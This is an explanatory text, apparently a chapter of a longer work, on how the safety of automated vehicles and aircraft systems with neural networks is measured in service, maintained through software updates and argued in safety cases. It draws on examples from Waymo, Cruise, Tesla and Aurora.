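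Simulated people who react can solve this problem only if they react realistically. If they always jump out of the way, even a dangerous car will hit few of them. Kusano and colleagues also don't estimate the risk that another car hits Waymo's after an emergency stop, because that would require predicting other drivers' behavior. A car that brakes too readily could therefore do well in these tests, and Waymo has to find that fault by other means.

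A test can also end too early. Scanlon and colleagues assessed only the first collision in each crash, which is reasonable for estimating injuries from the initial impact. But the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian did so while pulling over, after it had already hit them and stopped. A test that ended at the first impact would have missed the decision to pull over, which was the most dangerous one, so at least some scenarios need to continue until the injured person is clear of the car.

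## Measuring safety in service and handling failures and updates

Once a vehicle is in service, its maker can count real crashes instead of estimating them in a simulator. Deaths are so rare that the software will usually have changed before there are enough of them to estimate the death rate reliably. Injuries are more common, so the maker can measure their rate sooner.

### How much driving or flying is enough

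A fleet that has had no failures can show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below λ once it has covered a distance of

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

This is the earlier rule for test encounters, applied to miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used it with the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

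Even that shows only that the car is no worse than average. A car that is truly 20% safer than average would have to drive about five billion miles before testers had a 50% chance of showing that it is any safer.

For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the formula gives three billion flight hours. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of a thousand would need a thousand years to fly that many. Aviation therefore has to combine operating experience with development assurance, independent channels and analysis.

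Operating data is more useful for milder failures. Showing that a system meets the limit for major failure conditions, one per 100,000 hours, takes only 300,000 hours without a failure, which the same fleet would fly in about five weeks. An airline could collect those hours before anyone depended on the system by running a runway finder on ordinary flights without showing its output to the pilots.

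### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo has the most detailed public record of driverless driving, covering 271.3 million miles in five areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The approximate counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The last column uses the same exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its own crash rates, and treats the human rate as known.

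| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Range, allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The comparison takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. For example, it doesn't count a crash in which another driver swerves around a badly stopped Waymo and hits a lamp post.

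Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It then raises the number of injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that people don't report 32% of them to the police. It also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. For example, if people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. For a robotaxi that does 70% of its driving downtown, the benchmark should be 4.8.

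Both adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the result more than the statistical uncertainty does. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%, well outside the range in the table. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily calculate the uncertainty in this correction and that the national figure may not fit its cities.

The overall result also depends heavily on San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco has 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the crashes in the human benchmark. Outside San Francisco, the reduction is about 73%.

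Empty cars are another complication. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Unlike a human-driven car, which always has at least a driver, an empty car has nobody inside to injure.

The airbag figure is probably the most reliable of the three, because airbag deployment depends much less on how many people are in the car and Waymo makes no correction for unreported deployments. The reduction is still 82%, which is good evidence that the improvement is real and large.

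The mix of crash types also differs from the benchmark. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 in the benchmark. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, at 88 compared with 169, probably because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

Waymo's benchmark is the average of all drivers, which is easier to beat than the UN's competent and careful driver. If a tenth of the driving caused 40% of the injury crashes, as in the earlier invented example, the rest of the driving would have two-thirds of the average injury-crash rate. Waymo's reduction relative to that lower rate would be about 73%.

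### What the record shows about deaths

At the US average rate, 271 million miles would involve about three deaths. That distance is just short of the 275 million miles needed even with no fatal crashes, and Waymo cars have been in at least one. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. With one death, the rate could be as high as 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, which is above the national average.

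That crash is very weak evidence of how Waymo's cars drive, but excluding it because another driver was to blame would require excluding similar deaths from the human figures. A national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis.

Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Its cars were in three such crashes instead of 58, so they probably also cause fewer deaths. This assumes that serious crashes involving Waymo cars are no more likely to be fatal than other serious crashes, which the data can't yet confirm.

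### Independent checks

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Their main difficulty was that driverless car companies report almost every bump. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% of the reported collisions in Waymo's data changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

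Teoh and colleagues removed trivial crashes from the automated-driving count instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count. They started with 1,692 federal records from between July 2021 and December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. Of these, 736 were real crashes on public roads with the automation in use. The researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes.

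According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Because there were only 64 crashes, the uncertainty range for that reduction is about 59% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure despite the different method.

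The city results varied much more. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo's own estimate for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but in injury crashes. Part of the gap is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area as their benchmark, without adjusting for the busier streets where the taxis work. This may understate the reduction there. Waymo's estimate depends on a model of how risk varies between streets.

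The study's judgements are independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. Waymo's safety page also quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable as fleets grow, because people have to read every report.

Changes in reporting rules also complicate comparisons over time. The federal rule changed after 16 June 2025, according to Waymo's release notes (Waymo, 2025), and the new thresholds are closer to those for human drivers. A fall in reported minor crashes after that date could therefore come from the rule rather than from better driving.

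### Why Tesla's figures are hard to compare

Tesla publishes the distance its customers drive per crash while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, compared with about one per 700,000 miles for US drivers in general. The Autopilot figure measures the driver and the software together, so a driver who grabs the wheel and prevents a crash improves the software's record.

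The two figures also count different crashes. Tesla counts those severe enough to trigger an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure covers police-reported crashes. Such definitions can change the rate considerably. Waymo's cars have one crash per 1.5 million miles if the count includes crashes with any reported injury, but only about one per 20 million if it includes only those in which the Waymo car's own airbags deploy.

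The choice of road also affects crash rates. Suppose that, with or without assistance, a car crashes once per four million miles on freeways and once per million miles in town. If 90% of the miles driven with the software are on freeways, but only 30% of those driven without it, there will be one crash per 3.1 million miles with the software and one per 1.3 million without it. The software would appear to make driving more than twice as safe even though it had no effect.

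Driverless taxis would allow a fairer comparison, because no driver can correct them. Companies that run them must report crashes to NHTSA, but no federal rule requires them to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over a hundred million miles but an alarming one over a million, so readers can't tell from crash counts alone which company is safer. Requiring companies to report mileage by city and road type would cost little and solve much of this problem.

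### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's crash record stayed good while its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The closed-lane events that led to the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in any of the figures above. The human benchmark also excludes freeways.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the first part of the chronology. One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

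Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. In the version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June, the company promised software improvements but gave no completion date. It had begun installing the new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June, before the amended version of 2 July. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Both versions of the report list 3,871 vehicles.

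The problem returned in the autumn. The recall documents list eight closed-lane events from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

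California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction became public on 17 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo can still test on California freeways with trained specialists in the cars, according to *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026).

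On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one covering closed freeway lanes and the other covering junctions where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished the software update for the junctions on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes.

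Reports give different sizes for the November recalls. Rivers takes 4,488 vehicles from the filings, and this seems to be the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls* cites a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the June filing, so someone may have copied it from there.

On 30 November Waymo still had no final fix for the closed-lane problem, and its remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. The DMV has given no date for lifting the ban and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

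### Which earlier step could have caught it

Road works are foreseeable and belong in any description of a freeway's operating conditions. Highway authorities plan many of them in advance. The Phoenix closures were planned, so checking each route against a current list of closures could have kept the cars out even if the cameras missed every sign.

According to the June filing, the cause was wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a mistake in requirements or planning. A car can recognise the cones and still drive between them because its software rates the alternative as worse. Neither a better detector nor a proof that the detector is robust to small image changes would correct that.

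System-level testing was probably the best chance to catch the problem before freeway service, provided the tests failed any car that crossed the line of cones, whether or not anyone was working behind it. A car that drives between two cones into an empty lane would pass a test that counts only collisions.

The autumn incidents raise the question of how well Waymo tested the June fix. Suppose that cars running the old software entered one in 200 of the closures they met. To show a tenfold improvement, Waymo would need about 6,000 closures without an entry. The cars were back on freeways nine days after Waymo first installed the fix, so most of the evidence must have come from simulation and test drives. The DMV considered the earlier corrective measures insufficient, and the eleven autumn events would be surprising if the fix had been thoroughly tested. But without Waymo's freeway mileage,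 nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate of entries fell.

Something similar happened with school buses. Waymo's cars would stop for a bus with its red lights flashing but set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo deployed a fix by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA has collected happened after that date, so on 6 November 2026 the agency opened a query into whether the fix worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles.

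Waymo's incidents also come in clusters. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May because they all ran the same software and met similar closures. Human drivers' mistakes seldom cluster this way. The usual confidence intervals assume that events are independent, so they can be too narrow for a fleet.

### Cruise in October 2023

The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, mentioned earlier, belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's software misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so the car pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet.

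Even millions of miles of ordinary driving would rarely test how a car responds after hitting a pedestrian. If such a collision happens once in ten million miles, driving that distance tests the response about once. Engineers therefore have to create these situations deliberately, including ones where the software misidentifies what just happened. After any impact, a safer default is for the car to stay still until a person has checked that no one is underneath, unless traffic puts the car in immediate danger.

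Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Later that month the DMV suspended its driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and in 2024 it accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for the incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

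The reporting failure was arguably worse for public safety than the software fault. The American approach of correcting defects after deployment depends on companies reporting them promptly and in full. A regulator that reads only that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian thrown into its path will probably conclude that the car could have done little. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring companies to submit the complete recording of every serious crash, up to the point where the vehicle is secure, instead of a written summary.

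### What an update does to the old evidence

Engineers can often work out which functions a change to one line of ordinary code will affect, but retraining a neural network can change all of its weights. If a team adds 50,000 pictures of road cones to the training data, the retrained network may recognise cones better and cyclists worse, because it uses the same weights to recognise both.

An updated network can have a better average score and still fail in cases the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old network misses 100 of 100,000 test encounters and the new one misses 80. The new one may have corrected 70 of the old misses and introduced 50 others. The improvement of 20 could also be luck, since it is less than twice the standard deviation of the difference, which is about 11. If most of the 50 new misses involve people in wheelchairs, the company should reject the update despite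 the better average.

Regression tests check whether an update has broken anything that worked before, by running the old and new versions on the same cases and comparing their results case by case. The test set should include every past failure, to check that later updates have not undone the fixes. Like any test set, it also needs new cases.

The old driving record also loses some of its value. Waymo (2026) had analysed more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so its cars drove roughly 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take over 16 months. Between June and November, Waymo changed the fleet's software at least twice because of recalls.

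Discarding the old miles would be wasteful, because most of the car's behaviour stays the same. Counting them in full would assume that the update did no harm. A simple inequality gives a way in between:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + (share of encounters handled differently × failure rate in those encounters)

Suppose the old version failed in at most one encounter in a million, and the new version behaves differently in one encounter in 1,000. If the new version fails in at most one in 1,000 of those encounters, the update adds at most one failure per million encounters. Showing this takes about 3,000 encounters where the behavior changed and no failure occurred. The team would have to replay about three million recorded encounters to find them, but a computer can do the replay, and engineers need to examine only the encounters where the behavior changed.

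The calculation is only as accurate as the replay, and recorded road users don't react to the new software. The old evidence must also come from conditions similar to those in which the new software will drive. Millions of miles on city streets provide little evidence about the safety of an update that lets the car use freeways.

### Releasing an update

Before testing an update, engineers carry out a change impact analysis. They list what the update could affect, including the network's requirements and training data, the monitors, the fallback and the timing on the vehicle's computer, and decide which evidence to produce again. For example, a safety cage trained to recognise unfamiliar images may need new thresholds if the network has been retrained on new images. DO-178C calls for such an analysis when aircraft software changes. For a learned component, the cautious assumption is that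 retraining affects everything the network does until a comparison shows otherwise.

The company can then run the new version in the background on cars that the old version is driving, and compare the two. This costs little and puts nobody at extra risk, but the company can't see what would have happened if the cars had acted on the new version's decisions.

Engineers then release the update in stages, which limits how many people a bad update can affect. Suppose a fleet's 4,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day, and a new fault makes a car enter a closed lane once in 100,000 miles. If every car received the update at once, the fault would cause six entries a day. If only 40 cars received it first, there would be about one entry every 17 days, and engineers could withdraw the update before installing it on the rest. A fault that appears once in ten million miles would take over four years,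 on average, to appear on those 40 cars, so staging works only for fairly common faults. The 40 cars also have to drive in the same conditions as the rest, including at night, when much road work happens.

Reverting to the old version can also be unsafe, because the update may have fixed a dangerous fault. Restricting where the vehicles drive is often the better temporary measure. Waymo did this for closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records an interim remedy for cars that might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

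### Watching for drift

Even if a network stays the same, its performance can get worse as its inputs change, a problem engineers call drift. For example, new kinds of scooter appear, a city repaints its crossings, or a camera lens gets scratched.

Crash counts reveal drift slowly. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives 50 million miles in a quarter would have about 34 such crashes. A doubling would be obvious, but a 20% rise, to about 40, is well within normal variation. Companies therefore also track much more frequent events, such as hard braking, requests for remote help and warnings from input monitors. If a monitor usually flags 1% of a million scenes a day, a rise to 1.5% will stand out within a day, though engineers still have to find out what changed and whether it is dangerous.

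Later data can reveal some errors. If the car recognises a pedestrian at 20 metres, that person was almost certainly there at 40 metres, so software can search the recording for earlier misses without anyone labelling the images. This search can't find a person the car never detected. Aircraft allow a better check, because after every landing the airline knows exactly where the runway was, so it can measure the system's error. If the average sideways error grows from half a metre to one metre over a winter, it might point to a dirty lens long before it causes a bad landing.

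EASA's Issue 02 requires this kind of monitoring. Applicants have to decide which data to record in service, set target values and thresholds in advance, and use the records to check that the assumptions in the safety assessment still hold. The thresholds matter most, because without them a company can dismiss poor results as an exception. Since EASA doesn't accept networks that learn in service, correcting drift means retraining, testing and approving a new version.

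The UN's new texts on automated driving require monitoring and reporting for the life of the vehicles, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, requires car makers to have a management system for software updates. They have to record which version each vehicle runs and determine before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, they may need to have the approval extended before releasing the update. Almost any retraining of a network that steers the car could affect something the authority approved, so the manufacturer and the authority need to agree in advance how large a change in behaviour counts as affecting the approval.

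## Writing and judging the safety case

After finishing its tests, a company has to explain in a safety case why the results show that its vehicle is safe. The basic unit of a safety case is the claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence, such as a test report, supports a claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The context is what the claim applies to, such as one software version in one operational design domain. Assumptions are statements accepted without proof.

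*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) treats the safety case as the argument together with the documents it refers to, so a folder of test reports alone is not a safety case. Many companies draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

### A case for pedestrian braking

For the pedestrian-braking function, the top claim could be that the car meets the earlier limit of one failure to brake in ten million hours. The context is daylight, dry weather and speeds up to 50 km/h, and the authors assume one encounter with a pedestrian per 100 hours. Six claims support the top one:

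| Claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: one failure in 100,000 encounters keeps the car within the tolerable rate | Hazard analysis, driving logs | The logs come from suburbs, but the car will work in a city centre |
| Data: the images cover the ODD and have correct labels | Image counts for each pair of conditions, independent checks of labels | No image shows a wheelchair user |
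| Network: it misses at most one person in 1,000 | Results on a hidden test set, repeated on the car's computer | All the test encounters come from a few streets |
| Architecture: a radar channel misses at most one in 200 of the people the network misses | Recordings from both sensors in the same car | A parked van hides people from both |
| System: the complete car brakes in time if either channel reports a person | Simulations checked against track tests | The simulated brakes respond faster than real ones |
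| Service: the company will notice if an assumption stops being true | Monitoring plan with thresholds | Nobody has to act when a result crosses a threshold |

Together, the network and architecture claims allow one missed person in 200,000 encounters, which leaves half the budget for planning and braking. The architecture claim is the hardest to support. Showing it with 95% confidence requires about 600 cases in which the network missed a person and the radar detected them. If the network misses one person in 1,000, collecting that many cases would take 600,000 encounters.

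### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides argument templates for the learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to the road-sign network that Hawkins used to explain ISO/PAS 8800.

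The work has six stages. In the first two, engineers define the scope and turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the network. In the other four, they gather evidence about the data, the training, the trained network and its installation in the vehicle. At each stage they fill in a template with details of their component. If tests show that the network performs poorly in fog, they may have to go back, change a requirement and collect more foggy images.

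The first template assumes that the vehicle's safety engineers gave the network the right requirements. If they didn't, the car can be unsafe even when the AMLAS case is complete. Paterson and colleagues therefore recommend using AMLAS with guidance that covers the whole system.

In the fifth stage of AMLAS, engineers can use mathematical proofs as well as tests. If they use a proof, they must also argue that the proved property captures the safety requirement and that the mathematical model represents the network and its surroundings well enough.

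The last stage includes a log of assumptions to monitor in service. This proved useful for an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the team found that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard missing from the original analysis.

UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a minimum set of topics that leaves the structure of the case to the company. The standard's entries range from mandatory to recommended, and many describe common pitfalls. A team working through them for the braking function might realise that it had never considered people lying in the road. The list helps teams find such omissions, but a company could address every entry and still have weak evidence for most of them.

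### Waymo's case

The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is that its driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo builds the case from the methods it already uses to evaluate its cars. For each method, it has to show that the pass criterion is reasonable and give credible evidence that the cars meet it. It also has to check that the methods together leave no important gaps.

The arguments are in tables, with one column for limitations and another for counterarguments and the reasons for rejecting them. Safety experts who didn't develop the evaluation methods write the case. The people responsible for each method check that its description is accurate, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. The arrangement is sensible, but Favarò and colleagues call their publication a methods paper, and it outlines only one argument and includes none of the internal evidence.

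*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo uses its twelve release criteria. Some measure driving, such as compliance with traffic rules or how often cars stop where they shouldn't. Others cover whether staff have finished work such as the safety analyses. The person responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a mileage limit or a slower introduction in some cities.

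Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation but leaves them out of the paper. It combines the results by judgement because it doesn't think a complete numerical total of the risks is achievable yet. No criterion automatically blocks a deployment, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. This flexibility lets the board act on a worrying pattern that no single score reveals. It also means outsiders can't tell which results would have led the board to refuse a deployment.

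In November, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff, and found that the programme followed both the industry guidance and the international standard ISO 15026-2. The audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses its case, and the announcement reports no finding on whether the cars are safe enough. Less than a year later, Waymo recalled its cars for entering closed freeway lanes. The recall doesn't contradict the audit, since a company can follow good procedures and still miss a hazard, but it shows that a process audit gives passengers little assurance of safety.

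### Aurora's case for trucks

Aurora launched a commercial driverless trucking service in April 2025. It divides the top claim of its safety case, that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, into five parts. The vehicle must drive well in normal operation, stay safe when something fails, and cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The company must correct the safety problems it finds and be trustworthy.

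Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) says the company adapts this framework to each use. When a person supervises from the cab, the case includes claims about how that person is hired and trained and whether they can control the truck. The driverless case must replace these claims with others. An assessor can compare the two cases to see what has replaced the human supervisor.

According to *Aurora's Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*, the evidence includes test results and records showing that staff produced them with enough rigour and independence. Beuse (2025) writes in *Guiding the Industry* that the framework supported the launch decision and that Aurora has since completed safety cases for several releases. The public framework shows the top four levels of claims but not the evidence needed to check them.

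Waymo starts with its existing methods, which keeps the case close to what its staff do, but any gap in the methods can carry over into the case. Aurora's broad claims make a missing topic easier to spot, but they may not match the company's daily work.

### Aviation's built-in argument

An avionics company normally shows that it has met each DO-178C objective for its software's level. It doesn't have to argue that meeting the objectives makes the software safe enough, because regulators and the people who wrote the standard have already accepted that. This saves each applicant work and makes reviews more consistent.

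The standard leaves much of its reasoning unstated, which becomes a problem when a neural network can't meet an objective, such as the one on traceability. It is then hard to judge whether tracing images to data requirements would be an adequate substitute. A safety case has to state why the substitute is adequate, so the applicant and the regulator can debate a specific reason.

Researchers have combined the two approaches for the ACAS Xu hybrid controller, in which a safety net corrects the networks' errors. Christensen and colleagues report that the resulting assurance case uses GSN and links its evidence to the objectives of the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard. Its main argument is that the lookup table is the specification. If comparing the two shows that the controller always gives the same advice as the table, the controller has been tested against every requirement.

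The argument doesn't show that the table's own advice is safe, so an assessor should spend most of the time checking whether it is, and whether the comparison covered every speed at which the aircraft will fly.

### How to try to defeat a case

In a safety case, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. An assessor should look for defeaters for every claim, even those that seem obvious. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review procedure that was used on an AI model's safety case but would also work for vehicles. Two reviewers each examined a separate branch of the argument, listed their doubts and then criticised each other's work. The review team found poorly defined terms, missing links between evidence and claims, and unresolved doubts.

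The most detailed claims are the easiest to test, so it helps to start with them. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025) gives criteria for finding gaps and judging uncertainty at this level. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues also assess how well the evidence supports each claim.

The assessor also needs to see the underlying evidence. For the road-sign network, Paterson and colleagues give the same haze limit as Hawkins but call their graph illustrative. The safety case for a real car would need the measurements behind such a graph. Hawkins also accepts training images from a different camera because it has the same resolution as the car's camera and comparable performance. An assessor could reasonably ask for a few hundred images from the car's own camera, in case its lens handles glare differently.

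Every assumption needs a measurement, a threshold and someone who must act on the result. In the braking case, the company could log how often each car has to brake for a pedestrian, and restrict or improve the cars in any city where they brake for pedestrians much more often than the safety case assumes.

Double-counted evidence is harder to find because the same data may appear under different names. A company might use one set of 10,000 simulated encounters to support its claims about the network, the radar and the complete car. If the simulator makes pedestrians too easy to detect, all three claims lose their support.

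Finally, the assessor should ask what test result would have stopped the release, and when the company decided that. If no result would have stopped it, the test did not influence the decision. If the company chose the limit after seeing the result, as may have happened with one of SMIRK's limits, the pass is much less convincing.

### Two flawed arguments

Suppose a company argues that its car can recognise pedestrians in fog. The network found them in 99.9% of 20,000 foggy images, and for 5,000 of those images a verifier proved that small changes to the image would not change the network's answer.

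The assessor learns that the images come from 200 encounters and the developers added artificial fog to clear pictures. Even if the network recognised the person in every encounter, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The tests and the proofs use the same pictures, labels and fog formula, so an unrealistic formula would undermine both. The company also assumes that real fog will be no thicker than the artificial fog, but the car doesn't measure visibility. The company could limit its claim to clear weather, or test the network in real fog against a limit set in advance.

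The second argument is about freeway closures. A company's map lists 99% of them, and its network recognises 99% of the closures in its tests. The company concludes that a car will enter only one closure in 10,000, because the map and the network would both have to miss it.

But the engineers used the map to find closures for the tests, so they never tested the network on an unlisted one. The car depends on the network alone only at unlisted closures, many of which are probably emergency closures with only a few cones. If the network misses 20% of unlisted closures, the car will enter one closure in 500, which is 20 times as many as the company claims. To support the company's claim, the engineers need data from about 300 unlisted closures, none of which the car entered. They should also count how many unlisted closures the fleet encounters, because the map may get worse.

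### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues cite the MIT researcher Nancy Leveson, who has criticised safety cases, and tree diagrams in particular, for encouraging this confirmation bias. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

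Waymo's column for counterarguments helps only if the person filling it in wants to find good ones. Paying an outside team to look for counterarguments, and publishing how many it found, would be more convincing.

Another criticism is that nobody knows how much confidence a finished case deserves. If a top claim depends on six others, each with 95% confidence, confidence that all six are true could be as low as 70%. With 100 claims, each would need 99.95% to guarantee 95% overall. Many claims, such as the claim that the hazard list is complete, have no measured confidence. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed ways of calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they could give implausible results. Until better methods exist, a regulator would probably find a list of the most serious unresolved doubts more useful than an overall percentage.

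Companies also largely judge themselves. Waymo's own staff write, review and approve its case, and some of Aurora's evidence comes from internal audits. Even outside auditors may apply rules that the industry helped write. Aurora contributed to the SAE guidance on assessing claims, and a Waymo (2024) announcement about an earlier TÜV SÜD review mentions the company's years of work informing industry best practices. Some of this is unavoidable, because few people outside these companies know the technology well enough. An assessor who can choose tests, as in the UN's draft guidance, is a better safeguard than one who reads only what the company provides. The UN group plans to amend or improve the safety case requirements, among other provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

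Very little of the evidence is public. SMIRK has a complete open safety case, but the system exists only in a simulator. Companies can reasonably object that publishing everything would help competitors and attackers, but this objection is much weaker for pass marks or for the number of releases a safety board has refused.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. A 2017 report for NASA by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill examined their claimed benefits using more than 50 publications and interviews with practitioners, rather than a controlled comparison of accident rates. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through research case studies, which can show whether engineers are able to use it but not whether it makes vehicles safer. Comparing crash rates would be difficult because companies that write careful safety cases probably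 also do other things well. In a more practical experiment, researchers could plant known faults in realistic evidence, ask some reviewers to judge it with a safety case and others without one, and compare how many faults each group finds.
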